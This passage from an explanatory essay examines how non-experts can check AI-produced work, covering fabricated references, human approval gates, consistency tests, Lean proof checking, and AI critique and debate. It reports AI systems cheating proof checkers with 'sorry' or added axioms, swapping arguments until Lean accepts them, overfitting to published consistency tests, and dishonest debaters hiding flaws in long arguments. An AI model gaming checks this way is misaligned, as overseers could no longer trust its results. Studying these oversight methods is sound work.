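| A personality trait measured by counting words typical of the training text | Some experience of designing measurements |
| Rival methods rebuilt from scratch although the original code is public | Knowledge of the rival methods |
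| A recommended method that others had already published | Knowledge of the literature |
| A failed attempt to produce an effect that is hard to produce | Experience of trying |

Both papers were dense and hard to follow, even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to make them more readable, and both exceeded the conference's page limit. Many outsiders would have rejected them for those reasons alone, so neither is a good example of wrong work that looks right. If a better agent fixed the writing and the faulty logic, outsiders would lose these clues, but Nguyen would still recognise the recycled method.

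The agents had consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviewers listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding qualifications instead of changing their approach. An outsider with the same list would have had the same difficulty, because knowing which objection is fatal also takes expertise.

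Both reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than an outside reviewer. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same faults.

They chose the original authors because they consider ordinary peer review a weak test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and each time the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

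AI-written papers have already got through this kind of review. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three to a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana disclosed how many it had submitted, but developers don't have to. A developer who submitted 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could announce that one without mentioning the others.

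### References that nobody looked up

Nguyen recognised an old method because he knew the field, but reviewers also miss some errors that anyone could find. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, describes a paper in *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited fabricated references.

Topaz used an AI tool to polish a paper, and it inserted a reference to a source that didn't exist. He studies AI in healthcare and knew that language models invent references, but he noticed this one only when the journal asked him about it. His team then audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers containing 97 million references. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers.

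| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

AI tools did not produce all of these fabricated references, although Topaz considers the tools a very likely cause of the increase. Most of the affected papers contained only one or two, which suggests carelessness rather than dishonesty.

A reader can check whether a source exists by searching for its title, which usually takes a minute and requires no knowledge of medicine. Each of these papers had authors, and most presumably had an editor and reviewers, yet either nobody searched or nobody acted on the result. A fabricated reference looks like any other, and everyone involved can assume that somebody else has checked it.

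Checking references by hand would also take so long that few people would bother. The papers in the audit had about 39 references each. At the rate for early 2026, someone would have to look up nearly 11,000 references to find one affected paper, which would take about 180 hours at a minute each. A computer could do this easily, so journals could run the check on every submission. Bove reports that some journals use such software but that practice varies widely.

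More expertise would not have prevented this failure. Missed errors of method, like those Schroter and colleagues planted, are a different problem, because looking harder helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. The way to reduce misses therefore depends on which failure is causing them. A better statistician might notice biased randomisation but won't stop fabricated references, which reference-checking software could catch.

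Such software also won't catch cases where an AI system misreports a real source, like those in *Verified Misguidance*. A reader has to understand the source to notice the error, and in medicine that may take training.

Publishers had retracted 1.6% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Retraction may be too harsh where one reference in 39 is false and the study is sound, but readers need at least a correction.

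Some checks that seem to need an expert can become easier with the right instructions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each received online training and a tool that led them through nine questions about one manuscript. Eight were about whether the manuscript fully reported an important aspect of the trial, and the ninth was about whether the researchers had changed the main outcome.

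The beginners got 6.39 of the nine questions right on average, judged against two specialists' assessment of the same manuscript. The journals' usual peer review averaged 5.03, and flipping a coin for each question would average 4.5. The comparison probably favours the beginners, because journals don't usually ask reviewers to go through these points one by one. The beginners were also researchers, not members of the public. The questions were mainly about whether the paper reported something, not whether the researchers had done it properly.

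### Human checkpoints in AI-run studies

The evidence so far has been discouraging for human review, but Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report a much better result in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social-science research from the question to the finished paper 280 times. The main experiment consisted of 200 of these runs and used four datasets, including British health records and Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty.

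In half of the main runs, AI agents did everything. In the other half, prewritten procedures prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve first the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, so they couldn't choose a question or method because it gave an attractive answer.

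Three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctoral-level training then judged every run. They looked for three kinds of serious defect: a question the data couldn't answer, an unconvincing causal argument, and text that didn't match the results or the sources. They found at least one such defect in 72% of the runs without human approval and 16% of the runs with it.

| Main defect | AI agents alone (100 runs) | With prewritten procedures and human approval (100 runs) |
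|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Question that the data can't answer | 17 | 4 |
| Unsound argument about cause and effect | 15 | 5 |
| Error in processing data or running code | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **72** | **16** |

The failure rate fell most for the Qing registers, from 88% to 16%. These registers are also probably the data discussed least in a language model's training text. A search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, returned two results for them and more than 18,000 for the British records.

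The 16% excludes runs in which the person refused to approve a flawed study. Zhu and colleagues counted those runs as successes because the flawed study went no further. The agents working alone had no way to stop. In the group with human approval, 35 runs lacked a convincing argument about cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures, so the person must have stopped at least 19 flawed studies.

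Counting this as a success is reasonable, because it is a reviewer's job. But a different figure is needed to judge how often the process produces a sound study. At least 35% of the runs with human approval did not produce one, compared with 72% of the others. This is still a large improvement, but smaller than the fourfold one in the headline figures.

The three judges weren't supposed to know which group a run belonged to, but a record that ended with a refusal would have revealed it, since only one group could refuse.

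The main experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from human approval, because the prewritten procedures were introduced at the same time. Zhu and colleagues used the remaining 80 runs to test each combination of the two safeguards 20 times. The failure rate was 70% with neither, 45% with human approval alone, 35% with prewritten procedures alone, and 20% with both.

Across the four combinations, 13 of the 40 runs with human approval failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without it. This difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that human approval itself helps is only suggestive, although the evidence that the whole arrangement works is strong.

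### Gatekeepers without the training

Zhu and colleagues call the person who gave approval the principal investigator, the usual title for the scientist in charge of a project. They did not test anyone without research training in that role, and did not record how long decisions took or what information the investigator used. It is therefore unknown whether an untrained person would do as well, but some parts of the arrangement depend much less on expertise than others.

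Once a specialist had written the procedures, they would work just as well whoever was in charge. An untrained person could also require the system to commit to a question and a method before calculating the results. Of the 72 failures by agents working alone, 39 were mainly due to invented content or to text that didn't match the results. A careful office worker could find many of these by looking up references and comparing the numbers in the text with those in the tables.

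The other defects would be harder to catch. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors tend to rate reviews more highly when the reviewer has a background in statistics or epidemiology. People without relevant training also tend to accept too much, as Shekar and colleagues found when laypeople judged medical answers.

In one case that Zhu and colleagues describe, the system studied whether a type of Chinese health insurance led older people to spend more on visits to the doctor. Early drafts, which used an advanced statistical method, stated that it had. But people mostly moved onto this insurance when they retired, and poor health can affect when people retire, so illness could explain both the insurance and the spending. An untrained gatekeeper, such as a retired factory worker who knew how the insurance worked, might well have thought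 of this without understanding the statistics.

In the other case, the system studied whether health insurance for rural residents reduced inflammation. It compared them with city residents, who were not part of the scheme. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the insurance. A standard test showed that they were already changing differently before the scheme began. The drafts reported this result but played down its importance, and AI reviewers did not at first treat it as decisive. The investigator refused to approve the study.

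An untrained gatekeeper who read those early drafts would probably have approved the study, because the problem was stated openly and described as manageable. A specialist could prevent this by writing a rule in advance that any study that fails this test must stop. The gatekeeper would then only need to check whether the study had passed. Such a rule covers only problems the specialist has thought of, and it will sometimes stop a study that an expert could have repaired.

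An experiment with untrained gatekeepers would need different scoring, because under Zhu and colleagues' rules, someone who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero.

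## Tests that can be run without knowing the right answer

Some tests require little expertise from the person who runs them. In a consistency test, a reviewer checks whether several outputs can all be true together, which is often possible without knowing whether any one of them is true. In formal proof checking, a computer checks the logical steps of a proof.

### Comparing answers with each other

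Suppose a route planner gives the shortest distance from a farm to a railway station as 12.4 km, and the shortest distance back as 13.1 km. If all the roads are two-way, the distances must be equal, because a driver can follow any route backwards. A reviewer who has never seen a map of the area can therefore tell that at least one figure is wrong.

Software testers use metamorphic testing to check programs when they don't know the right answer. They run a program, change the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, run it again, and compare the two outputs. A survey of the method, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a program that labels texts as positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label, whether or not the original label was right.

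A computer can run a huge number of these tests because nobody has to mark the answers. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 rules for testing language tasks this way and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

A metamorphic test could also catch the refund program that always divides by 365. If one customer cancels in 2028 with 90 days left and another with 276, they have 366 unused days between them, which is a full year, so their refunds should add up to one premium of 1,200. The program pays 295.89 and 907.40, or 1,203.29 in total. If a computer ran this test on policies from randomly chosen years, about a quarter would be leap years, so the tester wouldn't have to think of leap years. The choice of rule matters, though, because the faulty program always passes a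 test that checks whether doubling the premium doubles the refund.

Correct answers always satisfy rules like these, so a violation proves that there is an error but doesn't show where it is. A reviewer who rejects both of the route planner's distances may be rejecting a correct one.

### Contradictions in strong systems

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to systems whose individual decisions people can't easily judge. Its clearest case is chess, where the best programs are far stronger than any human.

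Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions. The score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

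Small changes in a chess program's score after its recommended move are unsurprising, because the program examines only some of the possible continuations. A change of more than 0.5 means that at least one of the scores was badly wrong. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance. An amateur who would lose every game to Leela can see that the two estimates are inconsistent.

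These contradictions become rarer as the program improves, but slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving its score, they fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models to forecast future events. The table shows how often the forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

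| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records don't get worse over time, and running totals don't fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Two ways of calculating the chance that both of two events happen give the same result | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The bottom row is still interesting because GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on the simple rules but only slightly more so on the most complicated one.

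In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pair of decisions, even though lawyers may disagree about who should get bail.

Passing one test may not make a system more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule in the table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trained a system on a published list of consistency tests might therefore improve its results on that list without making its other answers more consistent.

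### Consistent and wrong

Answers can pass a consistency test and still all be wrong. A route planner that measures every road 5% too long gives the same distance in both directions, and it never makes a detour through a third town shorter than the direct route. Fluri and colleagues warn that when their own method finds no errors, this doesn't show that there are none.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models tended to be less accurate in medicine. They asked ten models to produce something and then judge it. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer its own question. Models often chose a different answer.

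Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in earlier AI answers. More consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict how many mistakes the model made on that topic.

The study covered only ten models and can't show that consistency causes mistakes. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads will look consistent too, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency. Still, these results give no reason to trust a medical answer just because the model that wrote it also approved it.

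### What Lean checks

Like Freivalds' test for matrix products, formal proof checking can show that an answer is right. Lean is both a language for writing mathematics and a program that checks it. The process has four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved results.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean, giving a justification for every step.
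3. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, a few basic axioms and results it has already checked.
4. A person judges whether the theorem and definitions from the first step mean what they were supposed to mean.

The proof checker Lean would have rejected the false proof that n is a multiple of 12 whenever n² is. The false step treats 4 as a prime number, and Lean would not have accepted that step without a proof that 4 is prime.

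The corrected theorem, that n is a multiple of 6, takes one line:

`theorem corrected (n : ℕ) (h : 12 ∣ n ^ 2) : 6 ∣ n`

The Lean statement means that for any natural number n, if 12 divides n², then 6 divides n. A reader who knows that the vertical bar stands for "divides" can confirm this with school arithmetic, however long the proof is. But the reader does have to check the statement, because if the author had typed 3 instead of 6, Lean would have accepted a proof of that theorem too, since it is also true.

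A system that earns rewards for accepted proofs may also cheat. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the result, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tests AI systems on 68 open conjectures from Erdős's collection, guards against these tricks with a program called Comparator. It checks that the submitted theorem and all its definitions match a trusted copy exactly, and rejects any proof that uses an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Users still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in, but the same software checks every proof.

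### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, and AI systems now translate many of them into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that the original proof can be wrong even if Lean accepts the translation.

One example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof is wrong. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on neither factor being negative. Setting x to 0 reveals the error, because the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is never negative in this range because neither x + 1 nor (x − 1)² is negative.

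Bastounis and colleagues gave the incorrect proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors instead of the ones in the proof, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean accepted it could easily conclude that the original proof was sound.

This happens because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean tests whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

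### Four derivatives or five

The main example in Bastounis and colleagues' paper is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether smooth solutions in three dimensions can break down is another Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a written proof that solutions can break down in finite time, together with a Lean formalisation.

One step in the written proof limits the size of a function's first m derivatives (its rates of change) using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it requires the first m + 5.

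The difference comes from an infinite sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink with the cube of the distance from the centre in the text, but with the fourth power in the code, which takes an extra derivative. The cube seems to be enough. The number of grid points at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so their terms add up to roughly r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum of 1/r² over all distances is finite. The four-derivative version may well be correct, but Lean hasn't checked it.

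Bastounis and colleagues also found an estimate involving pressure where the code reaches a different bound from the written proof, using a different argument. They dispute that the code matches the text, but they accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

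The mismatch makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down. It matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound in another paper, because no computer has checked that bound, and to anyone trying to learn from the written proof, which a referee still needs to read.

### Whether faithful translation is possible

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook author who defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solutions in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is school algebra if n exists, but if the equation has solutions for every value of n, then n doesn't exist and r is meaningless.

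Lean may not reveal the problem. Suppose the equation is x + y = n, which always has a solution, such as x = n and y = 0. Mathlib's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

To translate faithfully, the system would have to determine whether n exists. It can find a solution to an equation by trying numbers, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none. Even if it could settle that question for each value of n, it might go through 0, 1, 2 and so on forever without reaching the value it needs. For equations with enough unknowns, deciding whether n exists is harder than deciding whether any program will stop, and no algorithm can decide even that in every case.

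Bastounis and colleagues then build versions with more and more layers of this kind. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of a standard scale of difficulty.

This worst-case theorem rules out a system that always either translates a text faithfully or correctly reports that the text has no faithful translation. It doesn't show how often the hard cases occur. Programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop.

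Lean has another way to define the smallest number with a property, which requires a proof that such a number exists. A cautious translator could require this proof and return any definition of this kind that lacks it to the author. It would reject some good definitions, but the theorem allows that. Bastounis and colleagues seem to agree that progress is possible, since they plan to publish work on designing trustworthy translators. The theorem isn't a reason to prefer human translators either, because people have no general method for deciding whether n exists.

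The theorem also does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. The text and code differ because the AI system was free to use any argument that Lean would accept. Telling the system to follow the text, and having someone check that it did, might have prevented this without requiring anyone to solve an impossible problem.

Failures in practice are better evidence of how hard translation is. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined parts of the result. For one book, Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at a book on algebraic geometry and thought the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations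 were faithful.

These comments come from an internet forum, not a systematic audit. But McCarthy describes errors in the statements themselves, which is much worse than proving the right theorem in a different way.

### How often formal statements are wrong

People make these errors too. Formal Conjectures, a public repository that Google DeepMind maintains, contained 3,604 formalised statements on 2 October 2026. By then, its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to statements that didn't mean what they should. That is about one correction for every seven statements. The share of statements with errors could be lower, because some may have needed several corrections, or higher, because others may contain errors that nobody has found.

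The figures come from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, who give a more careful count for their own work. Over ten months, they hand-wrote Lean statements of the main theorems from 50 papers in the *Annals*, a top journal in pure mathematics. Mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed each statement in depth. The team then used two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for remaining errors, and reviewed what the models found.

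| Result of the AI audit | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 | 64% |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption | 7 | 14% |
| The formalisation contained a mistake | 11 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the statements were therefore still wrong after experts had written and reviewed them. Browning and colleagues fixed these mistakes before releasing the collection, and nobody has reported another since. They had started with the easiest statements, so the share might be higher for a typical *Annals* paper.

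The seven gaps in published theorems were mostly trivial. One theorem states that a positive number is no larger than an expression that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm and the whole expression are 0, so the theorem is false. It omits the assumption that ℓ is at least 2, which a specialist would supply without noticing but which must be stated explicitly in Lean.

Browning and colleagues found that papers don't always make clear which of several definitions they are using, for example of a "solution" to a differential equation, and had to ask some authors what they meant. A translator who picks the wrong definition may produce a statement that Lean accepts and that looks right but isn't what the author intended.

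One check in the auditors' instructions was to look for a short proof or disproof of the formal statement. A main theorem in the *Annals* usually takes many pages to prove, so if the Lean version has a three-line proof, the translation is probably wrong. A reviewer doesn't need to understand the theorem to be suspicious of such a short proof.

### Erdős problem 728

Sometimes the original question is unclear, so no translation of it can be simply right. Problem 728 in the online collection of Erdős's questions is about factorials, such as 4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. The goal is to find how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!.

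Taken literally, the question has an uninteresting answer. If a equals n, then a + b − n equals b, so both products are n! × b!. The first therefore always divides the second, and b can be as large as anyone likes. Erdős must have had some restriction in mind, but the website's wording didn't make clear what it was.

According to Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026 that settled one version of the question. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced the proof from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. People on the website's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on, and Aristotle produced a second Lean proof on 6 January. The forum accepted this proof as a full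 solution, the first to an Erdős problem by an AI system working on its own.

Lean could check both proofs, but only people who knew the subject could decide which answered the question. The same difficulty explains how Google DeepMind's system produced 50 correct answers to questions Erdős hadn't intended.

Reading an ambiguous problem differently can reverse the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system worked on part of problem 741, which uses the word "density" without saying which kind it means. The system disproved the claim for one kind of density and proved it for another. For a third kind, the question is still open.

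Sothanaphan also wrote up the second proof in ordinary language, with a lot of help from ChatGPT. He included a table that matches each lemma in the text to its place in the Lean file, and he pointed out a lemma that the code uses but his own argument doesn't need. A similar table for the Navier–Stokes paper would have made the five-derivative bound much easier to notice.

### What experts still have to judge

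Once Lean has accepted a proof, an expert who wants to know whether the theorem is true only has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. For some theorems this saves a great deal of work. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Almost anyone who remembers school algebra could learn to check that the Lean statement means this.

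For other theorems, judging the statement takes years of training. Someone who checks the Navier–Stokes result has to know what counts as a solution and what the prize problem requires. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts need this kind of judgment hundreds of times, from experts in each field. Formalisation is also still out of reach for some research. Browning and colleagues examined 207 *Annals* papers and judged that 30 had main theorems whose definitions alone would take a major research project to formalise.

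Where the definitions exist, mathematicians can accept results before they understand them. In extra attempts outside the main benchmark, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, a question from 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians haven't yet properly "digested" this proof and four others that the model found, but they are confident that all five are correct. Bloom, who curates the website that lists the problems, had chosen or reviewed the formal statements before the model started.

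Formal proofs about programs have the same limit. If the specification for the insurer's refund program also divides by 365, a computer can prove that the program meets it, but the refunds for 2028 will still be wrong.

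## Reviewing with the help of other AI systems

An insurance clerk who can't read code could also ask a second AI system about the refund program. In a critique, the system would describe a suspected error, such as dividing by 365 although 2028 has 366 days. The clerk would still have to read the contract and decide whether this was a mistake. In a debate, one system would argue that the program is right and another that it is wrong, and the clerk would decide which had the better case. An AI reviewer would give a verdict, such as "reject", and the clerk would decide only whether to rely on it.

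Critiques and debates by AI systems help only if the human reviewer can judge the arguments. The reviewer can follow an AI system's verdict without judging any arguments, but will then be wrong whenever the AI system is.

### Critiques and invented faults

Checking a suspected error is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could review AI output better if a model pointed out possible errors. The researchers trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. In one example from their data, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. Anyone could confirm this by checking the story, which mentions Minecraft.

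People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. When the summaries were written by people to be deliberately misleading, readers with critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising them.

However, a model can have information about an error and fail to pass it on. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models got larger.

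Critiques can also cause false alarms, which the number of flaws people find doesn't measure. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) looked at both. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code. For most of the training data, they paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs more subtle.

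CriticGPT caught far more of these planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the programming library.

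But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false reports. When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, they caught about as many real bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

These reviewers were programmers who could run the code, but a reviewer who lacks the expertise to verify an output may not be able to tell which comments to delete. Suppose 200 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A critic reports a real fault in 70% of the wrong outputs and a nonexistent one in 30% of the correct outputs, for a total of 140 real faults and 240 false ones. A reviewer who believes every critique rejects 240 correct outputs, and about 10% of the outputs they accept are wrong.

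A more knowledgeable reviewer might recognise 80% of the real faults and dismiss 75% of the invented ones. This reviewer rejects only 60 correct outputs, but the error rate among accepted outputs is nearly the same, at about 11%. In this example, expertise mainly reduces the number of correct outputs that are rejected.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In a debate, the opposing system has a reason to expose invented faults. Early experiments used two-choice questions about short stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine.

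In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used people as debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consulting a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 52% of the judges' errors with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% of the errors were due to mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid.

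In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with neither the debate nor the story. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because training on approval can make systems more persuasive anyway.

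But these judges had the skill to understand the text and lacked only the text itself, which a genuine quotation can supply in part. A layperson with a proof in algebraic geometry already has the whole text but can't follow it, so quoting a line may not help.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, using weaker language models as judges. Debate again helped the judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judges saw the same material as the debaters. The results there were mixed, and debate sometimes did no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers randomly chose which answer the adviser argued for.

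Later work examined public controversies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues reported that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after consulting one AI adviser.

### Weighing alternatives

A single system can also set out arguments for and against several answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an ordinary recommendation. The researchers recruited 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network. European law requires platforms to let users report such posts, but users may have to decide which law a post breaks, and most have no legal training.

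Each participant saw twelve posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post violated. A third of the participants had no AI help, another third saw one suggested provision with a short explanation, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For everyone with AI help, the advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

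| Participants who chose the right provision | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Weighing alternatives helped a great deal when the AI was wrong. It may have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right, though that difference could be due to chance. It also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 for a single suggestion. If both differences in accuracy are real, weighing alternatives gives better results overall when the AI is wrong about more than one post in seven.

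The damage also depended on the kind of mistake. Near-miss errors, which named a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech, reduced accuracy most. Out-of-scope errors, which named a provision that had nothing to do with the post, reduced it least, presumably because people could see that the law didn't fit. Weighing alternatives helped more with near-miss errors than with out-of-scope ones.

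The experiment doesn't show that the arguments made the difference, because some of the benefit may come from not showing people a recommendation. The single suggestion highlighted the wrong provision, whereas the other design only presented stronger arguments for it than for the alternatives. The participants who weighed alternatives also didn't write better explanations of their choices, so they may have found the right law without understanding much more about why it applied.

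### Arguments too long to refute

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to show the judge where a false argument goes wrong. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this by giving an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the flaw, even when they have good evidence that the conclusion is false.

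Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the step is sound, in which case the judge will probably side with the dishonest debater. The honest debater could object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. The debater who made the false argument doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so a debater could also win this way by mistake.

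*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low.

In the example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't show which estimates are wrong. As with the 100-step proof earlier, these estimates leave only about a 37% chance that every step is true, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

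An honest prover can run into the same difficulty. If every step is true, the right estimates are close to 100%, but the judge may be unable to tell 99% from 99.9%. With 100 steps, that difference raises the chance that the conclusion is true from 37% to 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. Their result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and it doesn't show how often real claims have stable arguments or how well people would judge them.

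### AI reviewers on papers with planted errors

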